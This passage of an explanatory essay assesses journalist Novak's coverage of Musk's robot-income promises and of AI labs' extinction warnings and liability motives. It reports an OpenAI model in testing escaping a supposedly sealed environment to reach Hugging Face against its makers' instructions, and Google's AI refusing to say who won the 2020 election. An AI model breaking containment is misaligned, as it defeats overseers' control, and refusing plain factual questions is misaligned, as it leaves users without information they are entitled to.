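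Musk was therefore about five years late, and wrong that only Tesla would have the technology. But the service exists, so anyone who took Novak's list as a reason to think it never would was mistaken, though Novak himself was careful not to claim that it would never exist.

### Universal high income

Novak's objection to Musk's social promises would apply even if Optimus worked perfectly. In 2025 Musk wrote that once robots do the work, there will be "universal high income (not merely basic income)" and everyone will have the best medical care, food, housing and transport. A universal basic income is a regular payment from the state to everyone, whether or not they work, and Musk's version would be large enough to live on well. In July 2026 Musk told the editor of The Economist that "money won't matter in 2036".

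Novak has answered this in several articles. Put together, his argument runs as follows:

1. Machines don't share out what they produce. An American of 1826 would be astonished by how much work machines do today, yet this has not automatically sent money to the poorest people.
2. Sharing is a matter of politics. Medicare and Medicaid, which pay for health care, and SNAP, which helps people buy food, exist because government created them. It could pay people to stay at home now, with "massive trade-offs".
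3. Someone will own the robots, and someone will have to run the payments. Musk rarely explains how that would work, and Tesla gains if people expect robots everywhere.
4. Musk has fought the programmes that already exist. He brandished a chainsaw at a conservative conference in 2025 and then, as head of the cost-cutting office DOGE, oversaw the departure of about 300,000 government workers.

Novak adds that the promise is an old one, citing Cronkite's forecast of shorter hours and Parade's forecast that robots would do all the work. He grants that humanoid robots "might be cool and beneficial for many future use cases", but he does not accept that they will bring everyone a life of leisure.

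The first step of Novak's argument is a little too strong. Technology spreads some of its gains without any new law by making things cheaper, as his own example of the phone in everyone's pocket shows. But his argument holds for the world Musk describes, where nobody earns wages, because people with no wages can't buy even cheap goods.

On April 16, 2026, Musk called for universal high income through "checks issued by the Federal government", which is a political means. So when Novak wrote that August that only politics could deliver such an income, he was no longer contradicting Musk on that point. A few weeks earlier, Novak had reported Musk's suggestion that the Treasury would simply print the money, and had replied that Congress would have to pass a law. The remaining disputes are whether anyone should trust Musk to support such a law and where the money would come from.

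Musk could answer doubts about whether to trust him by arguing that welfare today takes from people who work, while robots would take from nobody. He hinted at this when New York's mayor proposed cheaper, city-run grocery shops, and Musk replied that robots would really deliver the free goods that "thieves pretend to offer". But in August 2026 he endorsed a post blaming free grain for political decay in ancient Rome. "Distribute a benefit and you distribute dependency," its author wrote, adding that power goes to whoever controls the distribution. That objection would apply to federal checks whether people or robots did the work, so Novak is right that Musk can't easily hold both positions.

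Novak goes further and calls the promise a "brazen lie". It is a lie only if Musk doesn't believe what he says, and Novak has shown only that Musk is inconsistent. In July 2026 the economist Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, proposed testing Musk's sincerity. If money won't matter in 2036, he argued, Musk should pledge to give his fortune to charity by then, since on his own view he would lose very little. Musk answered, "I am actually going to do something along these lines!" Novak (2026) was skeptical in *How Much Charity Would It Take for People to Like Elon Musk?*, noting that most of the $474 million Musk's foundation gave away in 2024 went to a nonprofit running a school for Musk's employees. If Musk kept the pledge, it would be hard to argue that he was lying, though he could still be wrong.

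Musk argues that printing the money won't cause inflation because robots will increase the supply of goods faster than the money supply grows. To take an invented example, suppose people spend $100 a year on 100 loaves of bread, at $1 each. The Treasury prints $50 and gives it away. If robots bake 150 loaves that year, the price can stay at $1. But that $50 is still in circulation when the Treasury prints the next $50, so the robots must bake 200 loaves the second year and 250 the third. Once output stops growing that fast, prices rise. A tax avoids the problem by taking back as much money as the government pays out.

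The philosopher and economist Karl Widerquist has argued for a basic income for decades. In *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, Widerquist (2026) agrees with Musk that government checks are the best method and that automation makes them more affordable. He and Jack Rossbach estimate that a basic income just large enough to end official poverty in the United States would cost 2.67 percent of GDP, down from over 9 percent half a century ago. But he calls Musk's view of inflation "naïve, oversimplified, wishful thinking" and says the rich will most likely have to pay more tax. He also thinks Musk is focused on the wrong problem. Decades of automation have brought low wages and insecure work without a lasting rise in unemployment, so he thinks people need the payment now.

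Novak concentrates on who would get paid, while a writer at Semafor doubted the premise that people would stop working, arguing that they always find new things to do and value.

### A chart with no scale

In early August 2026 Musk posted a bar chart with the words "AI is a supersonic tsunami". The bars rose steeply between July 2023 and July 2026, but the chart had no vertical axis, so nobody could tell what was growing. In *No One Knows What the Hell Elon Musk’s AI Graph Means*, Novak (2026) first asked Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, about the chart. Grok explained a joke in the caption, referred to "whatever the metric represents", and said the message was clear. Novak then traced the chart to the investor Paul Graham, who had suggested that it showed the revenue of an unnamed company, so at best Musk had used one company's revenue to represent all of AI.

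Novak writes that Musk is "not necessarily wrong in the broadest sense" about AI changing the world, but he objects when Musk gets specific. He rightly doesn't treat a bad chart as evidence that AI is progressing slowly.

Musk's specific forecasts about AI are hard to judge because their terms are vague. In April 2024 he expected AI "smarter than the smartest human" within two years, and AI smarter than all humans working together with computers in about five. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic, offered to bet $1 million against AI being smarter than humans by the end of 2025. Novak reported Marcus's complaint that Musk needed to define his claim, since computers had been "smarter" than people in some ways for decades. In July 2026 Musk told The Economist that AI would exceed human intelligence in five years. If he meant a single human, his date had slipped from 2026 to 2031. If he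 meant humanity as a whole, it had slipped only from 2029. AI had become far more capable since 2024, so anyone judging the original forecast would first have to decide what it meant.

Musk also competes in the AI industry he makes predictions about. He has sued OpenAI, one of xAI's main rivals, and the case was at trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Novak's question about Musk's motives for hype is therefore fair to ask about AI too, although Musk's commercial interest doesn't mean his predictions are wrong.

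Novak criticises other rich technologists too. He mocked Tyler Winklevoss over Asimov's laws and Andreessen Horowitz over its video of fake schoolchildren. In the article on the chart, he made fun of Shaun Maguire, a partner at the venture firm Sequoia Capital, who had shared the chart and commented that many of his friends and loved ones "don't understand this yet".

His argument about income also applies beyond Musk. Semafor notes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has backed a basic income and suggested "Universal Basic Compute", a plan to give Americans a share of what AI produces. Altman would face the same question about who owns the machines, though giving everyone a share is at least an attempt to answer it.

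## Why is he suspicious of AI companies' warnings of catastrophe?

Musk's forecasts are mostly cheerful, but the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, also make frightening ones. Some of their leaders and researchers say that AI is an existential risk, meaning it could cause human extinction or permanently ruin civilization. Novak covered these warnings twice in September 2026. He complained that the labs seemed to be dodging responsibility for their own products, but he did not call the warnings false.

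### The resignation that set off the argument

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives", as the science writer Philip Ball recounts in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent. Coxon had reportedly spent about six weeks at Anthropic, or a few months at most, according to Tenbarge (2026) in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*. But his posts got far more attention than earlier warnings had, perhaps partly because Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders had said days before that AI was entering a scary, uncontrollable phase, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Anthropic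 insiders warn AI could kill all humans*.

Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay saying AI models were quickly getting out of control. He called for the labs to slow down together and for governments to regulate them, according to 凤凰网's *美综艺节目恶搞Anthropic CEO* (2026). Altman asked for regulation too. On September 26 the comedy show Saturday Night Live portrayed Amodei as a man begging the public to stop the AI he is building, while an inner voice tells him to lie. Strange (2026) writes in *SNL Roasts Anthropic's Dario Amodei As Stuttering, Double Talking Doom Hustler* that some skeptics suspect the labs really want a government-backed cartel that would push out smaller companies.

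### Alex Karp's theory

On September 17, Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, told CNBC that AI labs' talk of regulation was really about lawsuits. Novak (2026) covered the interview in *Palantir CEO Says AI Apocalypse Hype Is Mostly About Dodging Liability*.

Karp claimed that the labs use their business customers' confidential data to improve their models, and that "every single one of my clients is going to sue." The labs also say that their product could destroy a large part of the world, which is more risk than investors can accept. Karp thought the only way out was for the government to take something like half of each company and protect it from liability. Novak quotes nobody at a lab asking for this. Karp's explanation was that people in business often lead you to the conclusion they want instead of stating it. He added that the labs' investors might be "the mark",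 because the companies' value would collapse once the government took its share.

Novak called Karp's performance "characteristically bizarre", but wrote that he "made a fair amount of sense" about the labs' practical worries and what their chief executives want. Novak also gave an example of the problem with data. OpenAI had recently announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians working on the problem believed the company had used material they had uploaded to Codex, its coding tool. OpenAI denied using their work directly but couldn't rule out that their data had improved the model.

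Karp's theory is most convincing about data, since a company that misuses a customer's secrets can expect a lawsuit. The part about nationalization is much less convincing, because shareholders in an ordinary corporation can already lose no more than they invested, though the company itself can go bankrupt. Congress can also limit liability without buying anything. Since 1957, it has capped what the owners of nuclear power plants must pay after an accident, and private companies still own most of the plants.

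Karp has interests of his own, since Palantir sells AI software to businesses and governments and relies on models that others build. In July he had gone on CNBC to attack the labs for charging customers by the token, a small chunk of text, as Novak (2026) reported in *Palantir CEO Calls Drugs ‘The One Thing I Don’t Do’*. The day before Karp's September interview, Bolt (2026) reported in *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy* that Palantir's technology chief had dismissed the fears altogether. Novak normally asks who is making a claim and what they are selling, but in September he asked this about the labs and not about Karp.

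### Florida takes the labs at their word

On September 28, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, who was running for re-election, asked a state court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without proper guardrails. He made the request as part of a June lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT harms children and has contributed to self-harm and school shootings. Uthmeier argued that OpenAI could not regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*).

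In the filing, Florida cites OpenAI's own fears against the company, Novak (2026) reports in *Florida Man Wants OpenAI to Stop New Models*. The state argues that OpenAI concedes its product could end humanity and says only the government can make it stop, so Florida is "answering your cry for help". It also credits "the grace of the Almighty" for the fact that no OpenAI agent has yet shut down a power grid. Besides the pause, Florida wants the court to keep minors off ChatGPT and to forbid OpenAI from advertising it as "safe, accurate, or reliable".

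Novak noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had spent recent weeks arguing that the government should regulate them to keep humanity safe. "It all feels a bit like an effort to skirt accountability," he wrote. He argued that companies designed AI models, which aren't sentient beings, to interact with the world, so it is up to those companies to "engage in practices that will keep humanity safe". He thought a TikTok video by Anne Victoria Clark more or less summed up the labs' position. Her character has built a robot and wants payment for everything useful it does, but says it's not her fault when it breaks the law.

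Novak then wrote that Karp was making a similar argument, and added his own reason to take it seriously. If the government owned a large stake in the AI companies, he said, President Trump's Justice Department would presumably be less likely to sue them.

Novak is right that the companies remain responsible, but whether a model is sentient makes little difference to that. A keeper is responsible for a tiger that gets out, even though the tiger is sentient. A lack of sentience doesn't make the danger any smaller either, since a computer worm can shut down a hospital.

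An incident that Florida cites shows how both can be true. A model that OpenAI was testing in a supposedly sealed environment found a way to reach Hugging Face, an outside platform for sharing data and AI models. Many reports said it had "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that OpenAI had turned off safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and that its engineers had accidentally left a route to the internet, according to Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. Mitchell blamed OpenAI's security, which supports Novak's view of who is responsible. But the model also did something its makers had told it not to do, and they failed to notice in time, which is a small version of what the labs warn about.

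Florida's filing also counts against Karp's theory. In an American negligence case, the injured side usually has to show that the harm was foreseeable. This is much easier if the company has spent years telling the public that its product could be catastrophic. If OpenAI issued its warnings to escape lawsuits, they had the opposite effect in Florida. Karp could reply that the labs hope to win federal protection before the big cases arrive, but that would be a risky plan.

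### Does Novak think AI could kill everyone?

Novak doesn't take a position on whether the catastrophe AI companies warn of will happen. He comes closest in Novak (2026), *The New York Times Doesn’t Understand AI’s Role in Suppressing Wages*, published on November 6, where he complains that the discussion mostly concerns the most dramatic possibilities, such as whether AI will destroy humanity or leave everyone unemployed. He suggests that AI may instead make life a little worse for most Americans while the very rich get richer, and then writes, "Maybe. We don’t have a crystal ball." He doesn't try to rule out the labs' forecast, and his uncertainty about his own gives him no basis for doing so.

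Novak worries that fear of AI is holding down wages. When unemployment is low, employers normally have to compete for workers, and pay goes up. In October 2026 unemployment was only 4.1 percent, but wages had risen just 3.1 percent in a year, and the latest inflation figure was 3.7 percent. After inflation, pay had fallen by roughly half a percent. David Kelly, a strategist at JPMorgan Asset Management, had said on CNBC that workers felt threatened by AI and didn't have "the guts" to ask for more. Novak also cites a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston study in which people who worried that AI would replace them were less confident in their power to negotiate a raise.

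Novak states flatly that bosses are using AI to suppress wages, but later says only that it "could be weakening" workers' bargaining power. The more cautious claim fits the evidence better, since the Boston study shows that two kinds of pessimism go together, and prices can rise faster than wages for reasons unrelated to AI. Still, the idea is natural for a historian of predictions, because an employer benefits when workers believe a machine is about to replace them, even if it never does.

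In his everyday coverage, Novak often returns to who is responsible for what a chatbot produces. In June 2026 a summary of a defence bill amendment from the office of Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida congresswoman, went viral because it contained the words "Claude responded". Luna first wrote that her staff had used AI to correct "a draft text", then deleted the post and said they had used it only on the summary. In *MAGA Congresswoman Denies Using AI to Write Bill* (Novak, 2026), he argued that people who use a chatbot for summaries surely use it for bills as well. That was a guess, and Luna said that House lawyers write the legislative text and are not allowed to use AI. The article mentions extinction only in a joke about the office's carelessness, "Nobody wants Skynet to write our laws", which refers to the AI that tries to exterminate humanity in the Terminator films.

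He suspected a legal motive again just before the midterm elections, when Google's AI wouldn't tell some users who had won the 2020 presidential election. Google blamed a "technical gap", but in *AI Chatbots Won’t Tell You How to Vote* (Novak, 2026), he thought it most likely that the company had built strict guardrails to protect itself from liability. Jason Thatcher, a business professor he interviewed, agreed that AI companies "don’t want litigation". Novak also tried ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and none would tell him how to vote, though Grok's answer on immigration sounded to him like a more eloquent Musk. He was cautious about how much this affected voters, noting that only 8 percent of Americans said they used chatbots for election information.

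Chatbots are also used in Novak's own trade, journalism. In July 2023, while he was away from Gizmodo, its owner at the time published a bot-written list of Star Wars films and shows that put them in the wrong order, and the staff protested. Gizmodo (2026) promoted the daily AI newsletter it started in October with the line "Made by humans. Envied by bots." The announcement has no individual byline, so the slogan is the site's and not necessarily Novak's.

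### Critics who go further

Other writers argue outright that talk of extinction helps the industry. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that when insiders say their product could end humanity, they are saying that their work matters more than anything else and deserves enormous investment. He also argues that they distract people from the damage AI is already doing. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) makes the milder case that the warnings can double as advertising for the technology's power. Tenbarge says such claims are a proven way to build market hype and influence regulation.

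Seymour thinks the warnings attract investors' money, while Karp thinks the risk is more than investors can accept. Perhaps investors differ, but anyone who attributes the warnings to a financial motive has to decide which effect the labs were counting on.

Ball's view is closest to Novak's. He too objects that stories about rogue AI "misdirect responsibility", and he complains that Amodei writes about AI agents as if they were a natural phenomenon, like a virus. But Ball doesn't think the warnings are purely cynical marketing, and he accepts that Coxon and Hubinger acted in good faith. In his Prospect essay he argues that the industry has spent years teaching the public to see its founders as geniuses with uniquely dangerous powers, and that the founders now seem to believe it themselves. Novak offers no such explanation for the fear. Ball also asks how Hubinger arrived at 10 percent, which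 Novak doesn't do.

Other critics think the forecast is wrong. Nathan Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, calls Coxon's claim "absolutely preposterous" and recommends a post on the subject by Gary Marcus, the AI critic who offered to bet against Musk. Whether the forecast is wrong is a separate question from whether it serves the industry, so Novak can distrust the industry without rejecting the forecast.

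### Does a motive make the warning false?

A warning can be true even if the company giving it profits from it. Joseph Weber of the musicians' union had an obvious interest in warning about recorded sound in 1931, but cinema musicians did lose their jobs. When a company has a motive for its warning, that is a good reason to check what people without that motive think.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Scott Alexander (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties. More than half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. He points out that the heads of the labs gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. Altman, for example, wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued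 existence, and he co-founded OpenAI that December. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. He called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable".

This is strong evidence that the labs didn't invent the warning to make money, but weaker evidence that the warning is true, because a survey collects opinions, and AI researchers have been badly wrong about the future before. Alexander goes too far when he says that all the stories about corporate motives are "clearly false". Altman may have believed in the danger in 2015 and still find the warning useful now, when he is asking for investment and particular laws.

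### Who has to answer for it?

Novak's demand for accountability applies whether or not the labs are sincere. A lab that believes its own warning is knowingly building something dangerous and should show what it is doing about the danger, while a lab that doesn't is frightening people for no good reason. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* goes further and asks why private companies should have such power when AI risks many kinds of catastrophe short of extinction.

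OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told Novak that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves", and that OpenAI had already paused training its most capable models. The company had announced the pause the Friday before Florida filed its request, and said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. That is a better answer than the one in the TikTok video. But unlike a court order, the pause doesn't bind OpenAI, which alone would decide when the safeguards were good enough.

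Pusateri also said that rules should cover the entire industry and "not just one company". That could be an excuse, but it also raises a real problem for Novak's view that safety is up to the companies. A lab that pauses alone doesn't stop its rivals. Lawsuits mostly compensate people after the harm is done, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people. Anyone who wants to hold the labs accountable for a disaster on that scale needs rules that apply beforehand, which the labs say they want too.

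The details of those rules would test Karp's suspicion better than anything he said on CNBC. A law that made the labs prove their models safe and still let injured people sue would increase the labs' responsibility. If the labs pushed for a law that gave them immunity for passing a safety test, Karp would have been at least partly right about what they wanted.
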